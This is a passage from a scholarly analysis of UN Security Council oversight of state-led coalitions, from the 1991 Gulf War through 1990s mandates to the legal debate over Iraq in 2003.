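Malaysia's protest had even less effect. In January 1991, when it sent the Secretary-General its statements on the war of 17 and 25 January, it repeated its warning that Resolution 678 was not a blank cheque. Its term on the Council had ended on 31 December, so it could no longer call for a meeting or vote in one. The government also had domestic reasons to write. SOA-Informationen (1991), a German periodical on South-East Asia, reported that opposition parties were protesting and most Malay Muslims were hostile to the American-led attack, which seemed to embarrass the government. But Malaysia had raised the same objection in November, before the bombing began, so domestic pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

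### The closed session

When the Council met on 13 February, Britain proposed that it discuss the war in private. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed, with Cuba and Yemen against and China, Ecuador, India and Zimbabwe abstaining. The Council held six private sessions between 14 February and 2 March, according to the UN Security Council's *Official Communique of the 2977th (Resumed and Closed) Meeting* (1991). The public could not watch, but more than fifty states without a Council seat could attend and speak, and the UN circulated a verbatim record.

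Some speakers asked for UN control over the war. On 16 February Sudan told the Council that the UN should constantly supervise and review any action taken in its name, or the states involved might exceed their mandate. Sudan suspected that the bombing was meant to cripple Iraq as well as free Kuwait. Mexico, which supported the demand that Iraq withdraw, wanted the Council to hold a broader debate on how states were conducting the actions it had authorized. Although Pakistan had troops in Saudi Arabia, it called for a ceasefire once Iraq clearly committed itself to leaving. Their speeches appear in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Seventy-Seventh Meeting* (1991).

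Cuba had circulated three draft resolutions the day before. One would have created a committee of all fifteen Council members to examine the situation in the Gulf, consider ways to halt the fighting and report by 28 February. The coalition's members had an obvious reason to oppose a committee that would look for ways to end the war, which the committee Trygve Lie had proposed for Korea would not have done. Another draft asked the Secretary-General to resume his diplomacy. The private sessions ended without a vote on any of the three.

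### The Soviet ceasefire plan

The United States had itself suggested terms for ending the war. On 29 January Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, said jointly that hostilities could end if Iraq made "an unequivocal commitment to withdraw from Kuwait". On 15 February Iraq announced that it was ready to deal with Resolution 660, which demanded its withdrawal, but attached a long list of conditions. Bush called the offer a cruel hoax.

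Gorbachev then negotiated with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Moscow. Under the plan Iraq accepted on 22 February, its troops would start leaving the day after a ceasefire and finish within 21 days. Once they had gone, the Council's resolutions on Iraq would lapse. That same day, Bush answered that Iraq had to start withdrawing by noon on 23 February, Washington time, and finish within a week.

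The Soviet Union hoped the Council would reconcile the two sets of terms when it met in private on the morning of 23 February. The members made statements but reached no decision. The ground offensive began that evening, New York time.

The American objections to the Soviet plan were fairly strong. A ceasefire before the withdrawal would have given Iraq's army time to recover, and letting all the resolutions lapse would have freed Iraq from the Council's October finding that it was liable for the damage it had caused. Iraqi troops were also setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. But it was for the Council to decide whether an offer satisfied its resolutions, and it had never adopted Bush's one-week timetable. Under Resolution 678, the coalition could keep fighting without such a decision. Iraq had missed the deadline of 15 January, so the permission to use force was in effect, and the Soviet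 Union could not end it alone.

### Stopping after 100 hours

By 27 February Kuwait was free and most of the Iraqi army there had fled or surrendered. Powell advised Bush that the fighting could end, Schwarzkopf agreed by telephone, and Bush announced that offensive operations would cease at midnight Washington time. The same day, Iraq wrote to the Council accepting all twelve Council resolutions on the crisis. Bush had to consider his allies' views, and the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, was visiting the White House that day. The Council had not ordered a ceasefire and took no part in the decision.

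On 3 March Schwarzkopf and Khalid met Iraqi generals at Safwan in southern Iraq to settle the military terms. Schwarzkopf had little political guidance, even from Washington, when he agreed to let Iraq fly helicopters. The Iraqis said they needed them because the bombing had destroyed so many bridges. Iraq's army then used armed helicopters against the uprisings in the south and north.

### Civilian deaths and the retreat from Kuwait

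Early on 13 February, American aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a shelter in Amiriyah, a district of Baghdad. Iraq said the bombs killed more than 400 civilians. American planners had identified the building as a military command post and said they had not known that families slept there. Middle East Watch, a human rights organization, concluded later in 1991 that the United States should have given a warning before attacking the building because it had been used as a civil defence shelter. Commanders then tightened their review of targets in central Baghdad. Sudan raised the deaths in the Council three days after the bombing, but the Council did not order an investigation.

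On the nights of 25 and 26 February, coalition aircraft attacked columns of Iraqi vehicles on the roads north from Kuwait City. They blocked the roads and then destroyed the trapped vehicles. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand. The Pentagon argued that soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets. This is correct as a general rule, but it does not settle whether every attack was necessary or whether civilians were among the dead. The Council did not investigate these attacks. After an American division destroyed another retreating column near the Rumaila oilfield on 2 March, two days into the ceasefire, the United States Army investigated the division's commander and cleared him.

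Martti Ahtisaari, a UN under-secretary-general, led a mission to Iraq from 10 to 17 March to assess humanitarian needs. He described the war's effects on the country's infrastructure as "near-apocalyptic", but his mission did not assess whether the bombing had been lawful. Another UN mission went to Kuwait at its government's request and recorded the losses that Iraq had inflicted. The UN examined the damage in both countries but sought compensation only from Iraq.

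Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer who defended the legal basis for the war, was troubled by how the coalition had fought it. The scale of destruction suggested to him that the rules on sparing civilians "did not have much practical effect".

### Resolutions 686 and 687

On 2 March 1991, the Council adopted Resolution 686 by eleven votes to one, with Cuba against and China, India and Yemen abstaining. The United States had written the draft. After noting that the coalition had suspended its offensive, the Council set conditions for a definitive end to hostilities. Iraq had to cancel its annexation of Kuwait, accept liability in principle for the damage, release prisoners and detainees, begin returning stolen property and help find mines. In paragraph 4, the Council kept the authorization to use force in effect while Iraq carried out these demands.

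Cuba proposed eighteen amendments, and none passed. Its proposal to delete paragraph 4 won three votes. Its request for plans for a UN peacekeeping force won five, from Cuba, Ecuador, India, Yemen and Zimbabwe. The other ten members abstained, which left the request four votes short. The permanent members could defeat proposals for a larger UN role without vetoing or openly opposing them.

The UN Security Council set the full peace terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)* on 3 April, by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to respect its border with Kuwait, give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, accept inspections that would also cover nuclear arms, and pay compensation. Most sanctions stayed in force. Under paragraph 33, a formal ceasefire would take effect once Iraq accepted the terms, which it did a few days later.

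The Council assigned UN bodies to carry out these terms. It established a border observer mission on 9 April and a compensation fund on 20 May, and expert teams went to Iraq in May and June to oversee the destruction of weapons, according to *Security Council implements resolution 687, monitors Iraqi disarmament, creates compensation fund*. The Secretary-General appointed the observers' commander with the Council's consent, whereas the Council had never sought a say in Schwarzkopf's appointment.

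In a spring 1991 article, the scholars Bruce Russett and James Sutterlin asked whether a Council that did not control the fighting could control the terms of peace. Resolution 687, which set those terms, suggests that it could, at least formally. But the United States and its allies, which had won the war and still held part of southern Iraq, shaped the draft, so the Council had regained the power to decide but remained under their influence. Some governments later relied on the resolution to justify new attacks on Iraq.

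### The charge of precarious legitimacy

*Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making* (Weston, 1991) made the best-known legal case against the Council's conduct. Burns Weston used a test from the lawyer Thomas Franck, who held that a rule or institution is legitimate when people believe it came into being and operates by generally accepted principles of right process. Weston thought the Council had come dangerously close to failing that test. It had avoided direct responsibility for the war and left the United States to control events "almost exclusively". He also objected to the unclear legal basis of Resolution 678, the pressure on members to vote for it and the Council's haste in giving up on sanctions.

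The evidence largely supports Weston on control. Saudi Arabia's consent mattered at the start, and allies could hold back their own troops, but the United States planned the air campaign, rejected the Soviet plan and decided when to stop. Weston's argument about haste is weaker, because nobody can know whether longer sanctions would have forced Iraq out of Kuwait, and the people of Kuwait would have lived under occupation while the Council waited.

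Defenders of the war judge it mainly by its result. The speaker at the International Peace Institute thought the international community had met the challenge of Iraq's aggression "reasonably well", and said that 19 of the 22 members of the Arab League had supported the coalition. That figure is hard to reconcile with the League's summit in August 1990, where only twelve members backed sending Arab troops, or with the following January, when at least eight asked the Council to meet on the war or supported the request. Osman (1999) offers a better defence in *The United Nations and peace enforcement*, calling Kuwait the most systematic application of the UN's enforcement scheme because the Council moved in order from a finding of aggression through sanctions to force. The Council had in fact found a breach of the peace, not aggression, but the sequence was much closer to the Charter's design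 than in Korea, where the Council recommended fighting within two days.

The coalition achieved the aim that most members had voted for. It freed Kuwait, restored its government and did not march on Baghdad, although the mandate's vague wording about restoring peace "in the area" might have given it an argument for doing so. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that going on to Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate and broken up the coalition. The mandate therefore had some effect on American decisions, though Washington also did not want to occupy Iraq, and its Arab allies did not want it to. However, some American planners told the Washington Post in June 1991 that they had chosen certain bombing targets, including parts of the electricity system, partly to give the coalition leverage over Iraq after the war. This partly supports Sudan's suspicion that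 the campaign went beyond freeing Kuwait.

The other defence is that no committee could have run the war. This is convincing for daily operations, since fifteen governments could not have agreed on targets or kept them secret. It does not answer Weston, though, who suggested national forces under a unified UN command, with the largest contributor naming the commander. The weakness of his proposal is that the Council had tried something close to it in Korea, where fighting under the UN flag gave the Council no control. The Council could instead have questioned the coalition regularly, which would have interfered less with the commanders than either scheme. It needed only to hold the meetings that Yemen and Cuba had requested in January.

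## The legal basis for authorizing coalitions and the limits added in the 1990s

The Council named no Charter article in Resolution 678, and in 1950 it had only recommended that states help South Korea. Lawyers have argued ever since about what made either war a lawful exception to the Charter's ban on force. The answer affects how much control the Council has over a war, because it can withdraw power it delegated to a state but not a right the state already had.

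Few lawyers still doubt that the Council can authorize coalitions. *Security Council authorization of member states to use force* describes general agreement that the Charter's original scheme is unworkable and that the Council may authorize member states to act instead, although the exact basis for this in the Charter remains unclear.

### Where the power might come from

The most natural legal basis for authorizing coalitions is Article 42 of the UN Charter, on military action, together with Article 48, on who carries out the Council's decisions. In *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a report for the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and judges, Vinuesa (2009) treats an authorization as a delegation of the Council's own powers under Article 42. Article 53 already provides for something similar by allowing the Council to use regional organizations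 for enforcement. On the delegation view, participating states are using the Council's power, which the Council can narrow or take back by passing another resolution.

Basing the authorization of coalitions on Articles 42 and 48 raises two difficulties. The drafters wrote Article 42 expecting the Council to have troops under Article 43, and in Article 106 they gave the interim role to the five permanent members acting together, not to whichever states volunteered. Article 48 concerns decisions that members must carry out, but Resolution 678 did not oblige any state to fight. The usual reply is that a body with the power to order military action can also permit it. This is a good answer on legality, but a Council that only permits action depends on volunteers, who can refuse to serve on terms they dislike.

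Gladwyn Jebb, Britain's delegate in 1950, relied on Article 39, which lets the Council make recommendations. This fits the wording of the Korean resolutions, but a recommendation binds nobody, so it is hard to see how it could lift a binding ban on force. Either the recommendation gave permission to use force, which makes it an authorization, or the states helping South Korea already had a right to fight. In the second case, the Council could withdraw its recommendation without obliging them to stop. Boutros-Ghali reasoned similarly about the UN Command in his 1994 letter to North Korea.

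A third account relies on implied powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that the UN has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even where the Charter does not spell them out. On this account, the Council must be able to use states' troops because it is responsible for peace and has no troops of its own. It could also end an operation it had approved, since the power exists only to serve the Council's own task. But a test of necessity can justify a new kind of operation in each emergency, and it does not specify which controls the Council should keep.

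The last possibility is that the coalitions fought in collective self-defence under Article 51 and the Council only endorsed their action. Levin calls this a minority view and links it to the Council's habit of not choosing which states take part. Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the International Court, rejects it. Rumage (1993), in *The Return of Article 42*, warned that treating the Gulf War as self-defence would abandon "any pretense of Security Council oversight". The right of self-defence ends once the Council has taken the necessary measures, but Article 51 does not specify who judges whether it has done so. A coalition could therefore argue that the Council's measures had failed and keep fighting.

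Self-defence covers only the force that is necessary and proportionate to defeat an attack. That would have justified freeing Kuwait, but it gives much weaker support for unifying Korea or for the wider aim of restoring peace and security "in the area". Article 51 also refers to an attack on a UN member, which South Korea was not, so its allies had to appeal to an older customary right. In 1990 the United States and Britain had reason to invoke both self-defence and the Council's authorization, since self-defence let them act independently of the Council, while the resolution allowed them to pursue broader aims.

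Under almost any of these accounts, states would have to obey a binding Council order to cease fire. The accounts differ more when a mandate expires or the Council withdraws its approval. A state using delegated power would then have to stop, while a state acting in self-defence could continue. The question became easier to answer after 1991, because self-defence could not explain the Council's authorizations in Somalia and Haiti, which no foreign state had attacked.

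### The Certain Expenses opinion

The International Court of Justice came closest to the issue in 1962, in a dispute over peacekeeping costs. The UN had sent peacekeepers to Egypt after the Suez Crisis and to the Congo in 1960, and several governments, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay their share. The General Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were expenses of the organization, which members must pay under Article 17. One argument against payment was that the UN could raise armed forces only through Article 43 agreements, which would also have settled the financing.

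In its opinion on *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the Court held by nine votes to five that the members had to pay. It reasoned that neither operation was enforcement action under Chapter VII, so Article 43 did not apply. It added that even without the Article 43 agreements, the Charter had not left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation". It also presumed that when the UN takes action appropriate to one of its stated purposes, the action is within its powers.

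The opinion rejects the strictest objection, that no military operation can be lawful until states conclude Article 43 agreements. It is less helpful on coalitions, because the troops in Egypt and the Congo served under UN command and nobody asked the Court whether the Council could leave command to a state. Levin interprets the opinion as confirming an implied power to create peacekeeping operations, though the precise source of that power in the Charter is unknown.

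The Court also addressed the powers of the Assembly, which had endorsed the advance into North Korea. It described the Council's responsibility for peace as primary but not exclusive, but held that only the Council could impose obligations under Chapter VII. Vinuesa concludes that the Assembly cannot authorize force when the Council is deadlocked, though another group at the same institute read the opinion as allowing the Assembly to do so.

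### Conditions for delegating force

If an authorization delegates the Council's power, the law of delegation should set some conditions. Sarooshi (1999), in *The United Nations and the development of collective security*, argues that the Council must keep overall authority and control, including the ability to change or withdraw the delegated power. It must state the objective clearly enough for others to judge whether the states are keeping to it, and it must require reports so that it can supervise them. Sarooshi also argues that the Council cannot delegate some powers at all, including the power to determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. Vinuesa agrees that this power cannot be delegated.

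These conditions do not require the Council to command the troops. An American general could lawfully plan a whole campaign, as long as the Council set the aim and could still call it off. This makes the theory more workable than the schemes for a UN command that failed in 1947 and 1950.

Resolution 678 only partly meets the conditions, because its second aim was vague, its reporting duty was loose and a single veto could block withdrawal of the authorization. Hardly any government concluded that the delegation was invalid, though a strict lawyer might. This suggests that the conditions work better as advice for drafting resolutions than as a test of whether a war is legal.

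No court is likely to enforce these limits either. Vinuesa considers authorizations too political for the International Court of Justice to review. He accepts that in theory the Court could declare one void if the Council had exceeded its powers or violated a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. *The UN Security Council* (Cai, van den Herik and colleagues, 2024) recounts how all five permanent members objected when the UN's International Law Commission proposed to apply such norms to Council decisions. They feared that states would use the rule as an excuse to disobey the Council. The Commission kept the reference to the Council in its commentary, along with procedures meant to prevent abuse.

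In "Is the Authorization Authorized?" (2000), the Dutch lawyer Niels Blokker surveyed the mandates the Council had given to coalitions since 1990. He found that the Charter does not expressly provide for such mandates, but that the Council's practice had established its power to issue them. He treated the change in how they were drafted as more important. After members objected to the open-ended mandate in Resolution 678, the Council responded over the decade with narrower purposes, time limits and firmer reporting duties. Lieber Institute's *A Future for the UN System of Collective Security?*, which cites Blokker on the origins of the practice, is more critical. It describes authorization as a key development that made large interventions possible, but also as one of the main challenges to the Council's role in overseeing the use of force.

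### The reverse veto and the sunset clause

In 1993 the American lawyer David Caron drew attention to the reverse veto. If a mandate has no end date, a permanent member that leads the coalition can use its veto to keep the war authorized, even if the other fourteen Council members want it to stop.

A sunset clause requires an operation's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win a vote. To renew a mandate that lapses after twelve months, the lead state needs eight other members to vote in favour and no permanent member to vote against. Any of the other four permanent members can therefore end the mandate alone. Any seven members can also end it by abstaining, because that leaves only eight votes in favour. A permanent member that dislikes the operation but does not want to end it can abstain.

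| | Mandate with no end date | Mandate with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The permission continues | The permission lapses |
| What needs nine votes and no veto | Ending it | Renewing it |
| What one permanent member can do alone | Keep it alive | End it |

If an authorization has no sunset clause, a government has to be sure when it first votes, because it may not get to vote again. The Soviet Union voted for Resolution 678 and within three months wanted the fighting to stop on terms that the United States rejected. If the authorization had been due for renewal in February 1991, the Soviet Union could have bargained over those terms.

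The same problem arises with sanctions, and governments' views on it have varied with their interests. In December 1979, when Rhodesia returned to British rule on its way to independence, Britain declared that its duty to apply sanctions had ended. African governments and the Soviet Union protested that only the Council could lift them. The Council did so nine days later. In February 1991, the British and American delegates told the Council that it alone could lift the sanctions on Iraq.

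The Council had already used sunset clauses in peacekeeping. It first sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in 1964 for three months and to Lebanon in 1978 for six, and repeatedly renewed both mandates. But an enemy who knows the expiry date may try to hold out until then, and one permanent member can end a useful operation for unrelated reasons by vetoing its renewal. In February 1999 China vetoed an extension of the UN's preventive force in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. China said the force had done its job. Those troops were peacekeepers, but a veto could also block the renewal of a coalition's mandate.

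Caron suggested writing a voting rule into the authorization that would let a set majority end it without a veto. This would prevent the lead state from using its veto to prolong a war and a rival from using its veto to cut the war short. The permanent members would have to give up some of their veto power in advance, and the Council has not adopted the idea.

### Mandates from Somalia to East Timor

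Most of the coalitions of the 1990s went to conflicts inside states. In Somalia in 1992, the United States led a force to protect food deliveries during a famine. In Bosnia, where war had broken out in 1992 as Yugoslavia collapsed, NATO aircraft supported UN peacekeepers in towns the Council had declared "safe areas". France led an operation in Rwanda during the genocide of 1994. That September, American troops landed in Haiti, where the army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In 1999, Australia led a force to East Timor after militias supported by the Indonesian army attacked the population for voting to leave Indonesia.

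*Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023) includes a table that lists the authorizing clauses of most of these resolutions beside the provisions on duration and reporting.

| Resolution | Purpose | Duration | Reports | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 794 (1992), Somalia | A secure environment for humanitarian relief | No date, but a prompt handover to UN peacekeepers | Regular, the first within 15 days, plus a commission of Council members | A unified command, arranged by the states with the Secretary-General |
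| 836 (1993), Bosnia | Air power to support peacekeepers in and around the safe areas | No date for the air power | Through the Secretary-General | States or regional organizations, in close coordination with the Secretary-General and the peacekeepers |
| 929 (1994), Rwanda | Protection of civilians and support for relief | Two months | Regular, the first within 15 days | National |
| 940 (1994), Haiti | Removal of the military leaders, return of the elected president and a secure environment | Until the Council finds Haiti secure and a UN force ready | Regular, the first within seven days of deployment, plus UN observers | A unified command |
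| 1264 (1999), East Timor | Peace and security, protection of the UN mission and help with relief | Until UN peacekeepers take over, as soon as possible | Periodic, the first within 14 days | A unified command |

All five mandates are more specific than Resolution 678. The Council still left daily command to the participating states, and no UN official had a say in individual operations except in Bosnia.

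### What the limits did in practice

The stated purpose mattered most where the Council had been explicit. In Haiti it named the removal of the military leaders as an aim, so the United States did not have to argue that a vaguer phrase allowed a change of government. In Somalia the aim was a "secure environment", which Boutros-Ghali thought required the force to disarm the factions and extend its operations across the country. The Americans concentrated on the relief routes and ports in the south and did not attempt general disarmament. Their view prevailed because they commanded most of the troops. Vague aims had also given the United States latitude in Korea, where it did more than some governments wanted.

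Rwanda provides the clearest test of an end date. The Council limited the French operation to two months, and the last French troops left in August 1994 as the mandate ran out. But France had itself offered a short operation, so it is hard to say that the Council's limit made them leave. The limit also did not address the main objection, which concerned France's motives. France had long supported the Rwandan government whose army and militias were carrying out the genocide, and many of those responsible escaped to Zaire through the zone its troops controlled. Five Council members abstained on the resolution, but the Council had few alternatives because states had been slow to provide soldiers for the larger peacekeeping force it had approved in May. An end date can limit how long a self-interested state stays, but it does not help the Council find a more impartial state willing to intervene.

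Within six weeks that summer, the Council authorized France's operation in Rwanda, welcomed Russia's deployment of peacekeepers to neighbouring Georgia and authorized the American-led force for Haiti, whose refugees were heading for Florida. Each power sent forces to a country where it already had interests or influence. The Council set terms for each operation, but which crises it acted on depended heavily on which states were willing to send troops.

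Coalitions handed over to UN forces in Somalia in May 1993, in Haiti in March 1995 and in East Timor in February 2000. All three lead states were eager to leave, so the handovers do not prove that the limits in the mandates would have restrained a state that wanted to stay. In Haiti the Council had a formal role in ending the operation because it kept the right to decide when the country was secure enough for the UN force to take over. But the United States could have vetoed that decision, and only an automatic expiry date prevents this kind of reverse veto.

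A time limit can easily lose its effect, as it did in Kosovo. After NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the Council authorized a NATO-led force there in Resolution 1244. It set an initial period of twelve months, after which the force was to continue unless the Council decided otherwise. The United States, Britain or France can therefore veto any attempt to end the mandate, and the force was still in place a quarter of a century later. In Bosnia, by contrast, the European Union force that succeeded NATO's has needed regular renewal. This kept the mandate under the Council's control, but it also allowed Russia to threaten a veto in 2021 to have references to the international High Representative, whom it did not recognize, removed from the renewal.

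The Council now usually set a deadline for the first report, which tightened the formal reporting requirements, but it is hard to find a case in which a report made a coalition change its operations. Reports were more useful when the Council had a decision to make, such as whether to renew a mandate, than when a mandate was open-ended and members did not have to vote. In January 1995, for example, the Council relied on assessments from the coalition and the Secretary-General when it found Haiti secure enough for the handover.

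The "dual key" for air strikes in Bosnia changed military conduct more than any other limit. The term does not appear in Resolution 836. The Council had required "close coordination" with the Secretary-General and the peacekeepers, and in 1993 the UN and NATO turned this into a rule that both had to approve an attack. UN commanders on the ground requested aircraft, a senior UN official decided whether to agree, and NATO's commander decided separately.

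UN officials often refused to approve bombing because they feared it would make the peacekeepers a party to the war. Their fear had some basis. After NATO strikes in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage. Britain, France and the other governments that had sent peacekeepers were also more cautious than the United States, which had sent none. The UN's key therefore protected the contributors' interests as well as the Council's authority.

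Effective control over a coalition can prevent badly needed force as well as excessive force. This became clear in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces advanced on the safe area of Srebrenica. The Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support several times, and the UN command turned down or delayed their requests. NATO aircraft attacked on 11 July, the day the town fell, but too late to save it. Bosnian Serb forces then killed about 8,000 men and boys. More air support might not have stopped them, but requiring approval from both the UN and NATO made a quick response much less likely.

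Later that month Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN's authority to approve air strikes from civilian officials to the military commander of the peacekeepers. On 30 August, two days after a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market, NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about three weeks, with a pause. The Council took no new vote. Russia protested but could not withdraw the permission for air power it had voted for in 1993.

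## Old and broad mandates used for new wars, Iraq 1991 to 2003 and Libya 2011

NATO bombed Bosnia in 1995 under a two-year-old authorization. The United States and Britain relied on a single authorization against Iraq for more than twelve years. They fought to free Kuwait under Resolution 678 of November 1990, then cited it again for air strikes in 1998 and for the invasion of 2003, when they could not get a majority in the Council. In 2011 NATO used a new but broadly worded mandate to help overthrow the government of Libya.

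### The no-fly zones

In March 1991 Saddam Hussein's army crushed uprisings by Shia Muslims in southern Iraq and Kurds in the north, and hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. On 5 April the Council adopted Resolution 688, which condemned the repression, demanded that it end and insisted that Iraq admit humanitarian organizations. Five days later, American, British and French aircraft began enforcing a no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. The three countries added a southern zone in August 1992. The zones eventually covered about 60 percent of Iraq and lasted until March 2003, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation into the 2003 war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot.

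Resolution 688 did not invoke Chapter VII or mention force or no-fly zones. It passed with only ten votes, and China, which abstained, would probably have vetoed a text that permitted foreign military action. Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *By passing the Security Council*, cite the view that the resolution's vagueness was useful because it let China tolerate the operation without authorizing it.

The British government said it was acting "in support" of Resolution 688, but its main legal argument was an exceptional right to use force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. It argued that the resolution showed Iraqis needed protection and that customary law permitted states to protect them. The Council therefore had no mandate to withdraw if it disliked how the patrols developed. France left the northern patrols at the end of 1996, saying that the humanitarian need had subsided, and the southern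 ones in December 1998. The United States and Britain stayed and bombed Iraqi air defences that threatened their aircraft, at first inside the zones and later outside them as well. They called this self-defence, but that claim depended on the patrols being lawful, which Iraq and Russia denied.

### The strikes of January 1993

In January 1993 Iraq placed missiles where they threatened the southern patrols. It also refused to guarantee the safety of UN flights carrying weapons inspectors, and Iraqis crossed into Kuwait without permission. On 8 and 11 January the Council's president, speaking for all its members, declared Iraq in material breach of Resolution 687, which set the 1991 ceasefire terms, and warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft attacked on 13 January.

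The Council's warnings concerned the UN flights and the border, but coalition aircraft hit missile sites and related facilities. In a letter to congressional leaders, Bush (1993) described these targets as a threat to coalition aircraft. The United States cited Resolution 688, which Kramer (1993), writing in a German journal on the UN, considered a weak basis because it did not refer to Chapter VII.

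Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali gave the three governments a better argument the next day, when he told reporters in Paris that the raid had a Council mandate because Iraq had violated the ceasefire. The UN later corrected the resolution number in its *Transcript of Press Conference by Secretary General Boutros Boutros-Ghali* (1993) to 678, but Bush's letter quoted him as citing 687. The difference matters because the Council had permitted force in Resolution 678 and set the terms for ending it in Resolution 687. Later defenders of the strikes on Iraq quoted his remark as evidence that the UN had accepted their reasoning, but a Secretary-General cannot authorize force, and the Council never voted on his statement.

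### Operation Desert Fox

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and, for nuclear arms, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the weapons inspections under Resolution 687. After a crisis over access in early 1998, the Council warned Iraq in Resolution 1154 that further violations would have "the severest consequences". According to Lobel and Ratner, the sponsors assured other members that the warning did not automatically permit force. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 31 October, and in Resolution 1205 the Council called this a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 but again did not mention force.

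On 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised a month earlier. But the IAEA told the Council that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation" for the agency's recent work (United Nations, 1998). Council members were discussing the two reports in private on 16 December when the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, which lasted four nights.

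Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, told the Council that its Resolution 1205 had "implicitly revived the authorisation to use force" given in 1990. His American colleague, Peter Burleigh, wrote that the Council did not have to declare a breach each time. Russia and China condemned the attack, and Costa Rica, Kenya and Sweden criticized it. Sweden said it would have been ready to support force as a last resort, but that the decision belonged to the Council, which now faced "a fait accompli". Japan supported the strikes and, according to the Iraq Inquiry, so did Slovenia. Nobody proposed a formal condemnation, which the United States and Britain could have vetoed.

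The dispute was partly over the phrase "material breach", which comes from the law of treaties and means a violation serious enough to let the other side treat an agreement as broken. In Resolution 1205 the Council deliberately wrote "flagrant violation" instead. Saiontz (1997), in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response*, noted that the Council had not declared Iraq in material breach since 1993. Lobel and Ratner describe how it repeatedly refused American and British requests to do so between 1996 and 1998, knowing what the two governments would infer from the phrase. Greenstock told the Iraq Inquiry that his use of the resolution "seriously annoyed" the Russian ambassador, who had not intended it to contain a declaration of material breach. The Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, which records this account, adds that no other Council member supported the Anglo-American reading.

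### Resolution 1441

The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for four years. The Iraq Inquiry found that in 2002, as President George W. Bush threatened war, the British Foreign Office doubted whether it could still rely on Resolution 1205, which was more than three years old. The United States and Britain sought a new resolution, and on 8 November the Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously.

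The Council decided in paragraph 1 of Resolution 1441 that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", words it had avoided since 1993. It then gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm under stricter inspections. Under paragraph 4, false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach, to be "reported to the Council for assessment". The Council would meet on receiving such a report "to consider the situation", under paragraph 12. In paragraph 13 it recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

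Council members understood Resolution 1441 differently when they voted for it. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said it contained no "hidden triggers", as UN News reported in *Security Council members say new Iraq measure contains no automatic triggers* (2002). But he added that it did not prevent any state from using force to enforce the UN's resolutions. Mexico and Ireland said that force would require a further Council decision. France, Russia and China said jointly that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force.

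Byers, an international lawyer, describes Resolution 1441 as intentionally ambiguous. He thinks this reflects a practical awareness of the limits of law when war threatened, and a wish to save the rules "for better days". The ambiguity got inspectors back into Iraq within weeks, but it also let every Council member claim later that its own reading had prevailed.

### The revival argument

Britain's case for the invasion combined three resolutions. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, who was the government's chief legal adviser, summarized it in a parliamentary answer on 17 March 2003, which The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* reproduces. The reasoning runs as follows:

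1. In Resolution 678 the Council authorized force to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area, and it set no end date.
2. In Resolution 687 it ended the fighting on conditions, including Iraq's disarmament. This suspended the authorization but did not cancel it.
3. A material breach of those conditions ends the suspension and revives the authorization.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found a material breach, offered a final opportunity and defined in advance what would count as failing to take it. Iraq failed, so states could use force again.

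A good deal supports the argument that Iraq's ceasefire violations revived the authority to use force under Resolution 678. If a defeated state could stop a war by promising to disarm and then safely break the promise, ceasefires would reward cheating. The older law of armistices allowed one side to resume fighting after a serious violation by the other. Resolution 678 permits force to uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions", which can be read to include Resolution 687. In Resolution 687, the Council affirmed its earlier resolutions on Iraq, including 678, except where it expressly changed them. Three permanent members acted on similar reasoning in 1993 with the Secretary-General's approval. In 2002, the Council adopted a resolution that recalled Resolution 678 in its preamble and used the phrase "material breach". It did not adopt French and Russian proposals that it should "decide",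 rather than "consider", what to do next.

### Testing the argument

The purpose of Resolution 678 is open to dispute. Lobel and Ratner point out that nearly every member who voted for it spoke of reversing the invasion of Kuwait, and that to "restore" peace means returning to the position before the attack. But the resolution's wording is broader, and in 1991 the Council treated Iraq's weapons as a threat to peace in the area. The members' speeches favour the narrow reading, though not decisively.

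The ceasefire terms are a stronger objection to the revival argument. Resolution 686 of March 1991 expressly kept the authorization to use force in effect while Iraq met the Council's first demands, but the Council did not repeat this in Resolution 687 a month later. The formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, not when it complied with them. India and China had abstained on the March resolution because it preserved the authorization, yet both voted for the April one.

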